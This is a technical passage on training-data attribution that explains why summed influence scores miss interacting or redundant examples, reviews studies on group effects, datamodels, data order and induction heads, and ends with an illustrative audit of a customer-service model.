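The score overestimates the benefit of a second copy by a factor of two and underestimates the harm of deletion by a larger factor. The first error matters for claims like "more data like this would help", which are about adding weight, and the second for claims like "the model does this because of that document", which are usually about removing it.

Retraining at a few intermediate weights shows how far the linear approximation stays accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom's criterion is that, in a well-behaved training routine, doubling a small change in weight should roughly double the change in the measurement. In the example, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 is five times as large a change as lowering it to 0.9, but it has about seven times the effect, so extrapolating to zero may be inaccurate.

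### Effects that do not add up

Every method here predicts the effect of deleting a group of training examples by adding up their scores. This sum can be wrong even if no single score is extrapolated too far, because the effects of training examples can depend on each other.

Suppose that a model learns a fact if either of two copies of it is in the training data. With weights $a$ and $b$ on the copies, let the outcome be

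$$y=1-(1-a)(1-b),$$

which is 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1-b$. At $a=b=1$ this is zero, and so is the derivative with respect to $b$. Both scores are exact, and deleting either copy on its own really does change nothing. Yet deleting both lowers the outcome from 1 to 0, while the scores add up to a predicted change of zero.

A better inverse Hessian or a longer sampling chain would give the same two zeros. Including second derivatives solves the problem for two copies, because the mixed derivative is −1 and accounts for the whole change. With three copies, however, all the second derivatives are zero as well. (In a real model the loss on a well-learned fact is small rather than zero, so the copies would get small scores whose sum is far too small.)

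Philosophers call this situation *overdetermination*. In the usual example, two marksmen fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. The victim still dies if either shot is removed, so a test that removes one shot at a time finds no cause of death. One common response is to treat the two shots together as the cause, which for training data means deleting groups of examples. Another is to test each shot with the other absent. With $b=0$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is 1, so a copy that has no effect in the full dataset has the largest possible effect once the other copy is removed.

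In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested classical influence scores on logistic regression, where the usual problems with neural networks don't arise. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Many groups were deliberately coherent, such as clusters of similar points or the points with the highest scores for one query. The groups' summed scores had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the effects measured by retraining, but they usually underestimated the size of those effects.

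The cause is the same as for $x=5$ in the three-point example: deleting data also removes some of the curvature that keeps the parameters in place. When the group consists of copies of one point, its effect on a linear model's prediction is approximately the summed score multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is the share of the curvature in the point's direction that the copies supply. For $x=5$, $q$ is a third and the factor is 1.5. If a group supplies nine tenths of the curvature, the factor is 10. Two groups with equal summed scores can therefore have very different effects, depending on how much similar data remains.

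Koh and colleagues used this to construct synthetic data on which the scores ranked groups poorly. In another construction, some summed scores had the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate. The researchers could not explain why the scores worked so much better on real datasets, and left open whether they would also work well for neural networks. At least one neural network result is discouraging. In the arithmetic experiments, worked examples had a small average score, but deleting all of them stopped the model from solving any test problem.

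### When a linear predictor is good enough

Additive scores can be useful even when effects interact. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) studied training sets that include each example independently with probability $p$. They proved that the best linear predictor of the outcome, fitted by retraining on many such sets, gives each example a coefficient equal to its average effect over random selections of the other examples, and that the remaining error comes entirely from interactions.

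When $p=1/2$, each of the two copies matters only if the other is absent, which happens half the time, so its average effect is 0.5. The two effects add up to 1, the correct effect of deleting both. But the predictor still gives 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for zero, one and two copies instead of 0, 1 and 1. When $p=0.99$, each average effect is only 0.01. The derivatives at full weight correspond to the limit as $p$ approaches 1, where both scores are 0.

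A score depends on how much of the other data is removed. Averaging over random half-sized datasets helps when a fact appears in two copies, but not when it appears in ten. If any one copy is enough for the model to learn the fact, each of the ten has an average effect of $1/512$ when every example is kept with probability $p=1/2$. These effects sum to about 0.02, although deleting all ten copies removes the fact. Saunshi and colleagues also identify simple settings where the sum is wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

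They explain the success of linear predictors by *noise stability*, which measures how similar the outcome is for two overlapping training sets. To form the second set, keep each example's inclusion or exclusion from the first with probability $\rho$, and otherwise draw it afresh. Let $\bar h(\rho)$ be the average product of the two outcomes, divided by the average squared outcome. The share of the squared outcome that the best linear predictor misses is then at most

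$$\frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If replacing much of the data barely changes the outcome, strong interactions between training examples are unlikely. In an experiment with 1,000 test examples, about 44% had a stability above 0.9. Stability was low for examples near the network's decision boundary, so additive scores are least trustworthy for the predictions that different training data could most easily have changed.

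The bound can look more reassuring than it is, because it counts the constant part of the outcome as correctly predicted. In the two-copy example at $p=1/2$, the linear predictor misses only a twelfth of the squared outcome but a third of the variation between training sets, which is what an auditor cares about. The practical advantage of the approach is that it can estimate the error of the best linear predictor without fitting that predictor, and the number of retrained models it needs doesn't grow with dataset size.

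### A high LDS does not validate the top of the ranking

The LDS compares summed scores with the results of retraining on random subsets. A high value is good evidence that the scores predict the effects of random removals of the same size, but people usually use the scores to pick a few top-scoring examples and call them causes.

Small random removals rarely take out the combinations of examples that matter. Suppose a fact appears twice in the training data and each subset leaves out a random 1% of the data. The chance that a subset leaves out both copies is about 1 in 10,000, so the chance that at least one of 100 subsets does is about 1%. A method could therefore reach a linear datamodeling score (LDS) close to 1 while giving both copies a score of zero. Leaving out half the data would remove both copies in about a quarter of the subsets and expose the error, which is one reason to prefer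 larger removals even though they lower the LDS.

The few highest scores can also be completely wrong without lowering the LDS much. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples whose effects are additive and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A method gives a score of 5 to ten examples that have no effect, and scores the rest correctly. Those ten will almost certainly be the top ten, because the largest true effect among 10,000 is normally about 4. The LDS would still be about 0.99, since ten examples contribute very little to the sum over a random subset. Such errors are more likely among the top scores, because an example can rank highly through either a large effect or a large error.

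Deleting the highest-ranked examples and retraining, as in the tests of SOURCE, directly checks the top of the ranking. This detects spurious high scores and can reveal effects that appear only when similar examples are removed together. It provides little evidence about the rest of the ranking, so the two tests complement each other.

Comparing the removal of top-ranked documents with the removal of random ones controls for the loss of data in general, but not for topic, format or length. If the query is a chemistry question and the top-ranked documents are all about chemistry, removing any other chemistry documents might have the same effect. A matched control group of lower-ranked chemistry documents would show whether the ranking carries information beyond the topic.

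### Evidence from the order of the data

When retraining is not possible, a completed run can sometimes serve as an experiment. In a single pass through shuffled data, the model trains on the texts in random order. Lesci and colleagues used this randomness by comparing the model's improvement on a trained batch with its improvement on held-out texts, a method economists call *difference-in-differences*.

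The estimate is causal only under two assumptions. The first is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is hard to doubt when the data order is fixed in advance. The second, called *parallel trends*, is that without this training the model would have improved equally on the batch and the held-out texts. This is weaker than requiring both sets of texts to come from the same distribution, since the held-out texts may be harder. It would fail if, for instance, later training data overlapped more with the batch than with the held-out texts.

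The researchers applied this method to the Pythia models, using 16,300 sequences and 96 checkpoints. Because the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, they had to treat all the batches between two checkpoints as one. The 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting effect. In larger models, the average effect faded and then levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many batches was no longer statistically significant, and the most recent batches had the strongest effects.

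Unlike an influence score, this estimate involves no derivative. It measures the full effect of texts the model trained on in the actual run. But it can't isolate the effect of a single text, because nobody can observe how the model would have performed on that text without training on it. Extending the estimate to other queries is also hard, because there is usually no natural control: a comparable query affected by the same training except for the batch in question.

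### Does retraining close the gap?

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used classical influence scores to choose data, then retrained to see whether the data had the predicted effect. They measured the strength of a single attention head, usually an induction head. Using only that head's parameters, they computed EK-FAC scores for every training sequence in the period when the head forms. For Pythia-14M, they scored about a million sequences and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores.

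They then retrained four Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters) with the original seeds and data order. In some runs they masked the gradients of the selected sequences, and in others they inserted extra copies. Masking suppressed or delayed the head, and extra copies made it form faster. Masking or copying random sequences had little effect. The selected sequences contained a lot of repetitive material such as LaTeX, XML and strings of near-nonsense.

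This makes it considerably more plausible that a derivative can predict the effect of deleting data. The scores predicted which way a large, real change to the data would move the head, in both directions and at four model sizes. The comparison is between groups, so it doesn't validate the size of any score or the ranking of individual sequences.

Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that the selected sequences affected how soon the induction head formed, although the team describes them as necessary for the circuit to develop. Heads trained with and without the sequences eventually reached similar strengths. Induction scores still rose noticeably when the team masked 95% of the sequences in the window at random, and high-scoring sequences from other stages of training worked as substitutes. The training data therefore contained far more than was needed to form the head.

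A further experiment suggests that the repetitive structure of these sequences matters. The team asked a language model to describe the patterns in 2,000 top-ranked sequences and to write programs that generate similar text. Adding the synthetic text raised the head's strength at the end of the window by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. This is better evidence for the role of structure than reading the top-ranked sequences would be, because the experiment varies the structure while replacing the original content.

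### What no score provides

Even a perfectly accurate score relates an example's weight to the measurement without revealing the mechanism that connects them. The same score could arise because the model memorised a phrase, acquired a general skill or learned the format of the answer. Chen and colleagues attributed the behaviour of one component, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because their scores count only the direct effect on the chosen head and leave out effects that pass through earlier heads. In the same retraining runs, in-context learning (the ability to predict better as more context becomes available) also rose and fell with the induction heads. The team interpret this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability. But the data could have affected the two separately, and the team acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible. Establishing the link would also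 require intervening on the heads while keeping the training data fixed.

An influence score also does not show which property of the data matters. In a medical text dataset, Koh and colleagues studied hand-written rules that each labelled many training examples. A rule's influence increased with the number of examples it labelled but not with its accuracy. This was partly because each rule assigned only one kind of label, so removing the examples it labelled shifted the balance between the classes. Koh and colleagues stated that they were not claiming these associations were causal.

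An influence score does not account for why an example was in the training data. Suppose that a training set contains a news agency's story and 50 reprints of it. The original's score estimates the effect of removing the original while keeping the reprints. If the agency had never published the story, the reprints would not exist either, and the effect on the model could be far larger. To estimate that effect, an auditor has to know where the documents came from and change the weights of all 51 together.

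Assigning responsibility requires a judgement beyond the influence score. A score of zero does not rule out responsibility for the author of one of two redundant copies, just as the other marksman's shot does not excuse either of the two marksmen. Nor does a large score establish fault, since the author may not have known that anyone would train on the text, and the developer chose the data filters and the learning rate. Dividing credit among contributors also requires a rule. The *Shapley value*, for example, averages an example's effect over all the orders in which the data could arrive, which gives each of the two copies half the credit. That may be a fair way to divide a payment, but its fairness comes from the rule rather than the causal effects.

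### A worked audit

This example, with invented numbers, shows how to get from a score to a defensible claim. A company fine-tunes a language model on 40,000 customer-service tickets. The model often promises refunds within 90 days, although the policy changed to 30 days last year. An auditor suspects that the older tickets are the cause.

The auditor first defines the measurement as the log-probability of "90 days" minus that of "30 days", averaged over 50 prompts. A positive score therefore means that a ticket promotes the wrong promise. Because the company kept the initial parameters, data order and optimiser settings, the auditor can score every ticket in one backward sweep with MAGIC. The auditor then retrains the model 48 times, each time without a random 1% of the tickets, and finds an LDS of 0.95. The scores therefore predict the effects of small random removals well, but the auditor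 can't yet say that any ticket caused the behaviour.

Of the 200 highest-ranked tickets, 130 quote the old policy. A text search finds 900 such tickets, most with scores near zero. These low-scoring tickets could be redundant copies, so their scores alone are not enough reason to dismiss them. The auditor therefore decides in advance to delete several groups of tickets by setting their weights to zero, which keeps all other tickets in their original batches. For each deletion, the auditor trains the model once with the original random choices and five times with new seeds. The auditor then measures the share of 200 new refund questions that the model answers with "90 days".

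| Deleted tickets | Original random choices | Average over five new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 79% |
| 900 random tickets | 81% | 80% |
| 900 refund tickets that don't mention the old policy | 77% | 76% |
| The 200 highest-ranked tickets | 70% | 72% |
| All 900 old-policy tickets | 5% | 6% |
| 850 of the 900 old-policy tickets, chosen at random | 64% | 61% |

The matched refund tickets show that losing refund data in general explains little of the effect. Deleting the top 200 tickets has a modest effect because hundreds of old-policy tickets remain. The last row confirms that these tickets are redundant, since 50 tickets are enough to produce most of the behaviour.

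The auditor can now say that training on the old-policy tickets caused this model to promise 90 days in most of its replies, and that new runs of the same procedure would probably do the same. The experiment doesn't show that any one ticket was responsible, or why the old tickets were still in the dataset. The auditor would have to check the company's records to find out why they were there.

The deletions established the causal claim after the scores had revealed the pattern. Scoring and deletion together took the equivalent of about 90 fine-tuning runs, most of them for the random removals and the new seeds. That many complete pretraining runs would be infeasible. An auditor could instead continue training from a saved checkpoint with and without the suspect data, as Lee and colleagues did when they deleted whole families of arithmetic text. The claim would then cover only what the model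 learned after that checkpoint.
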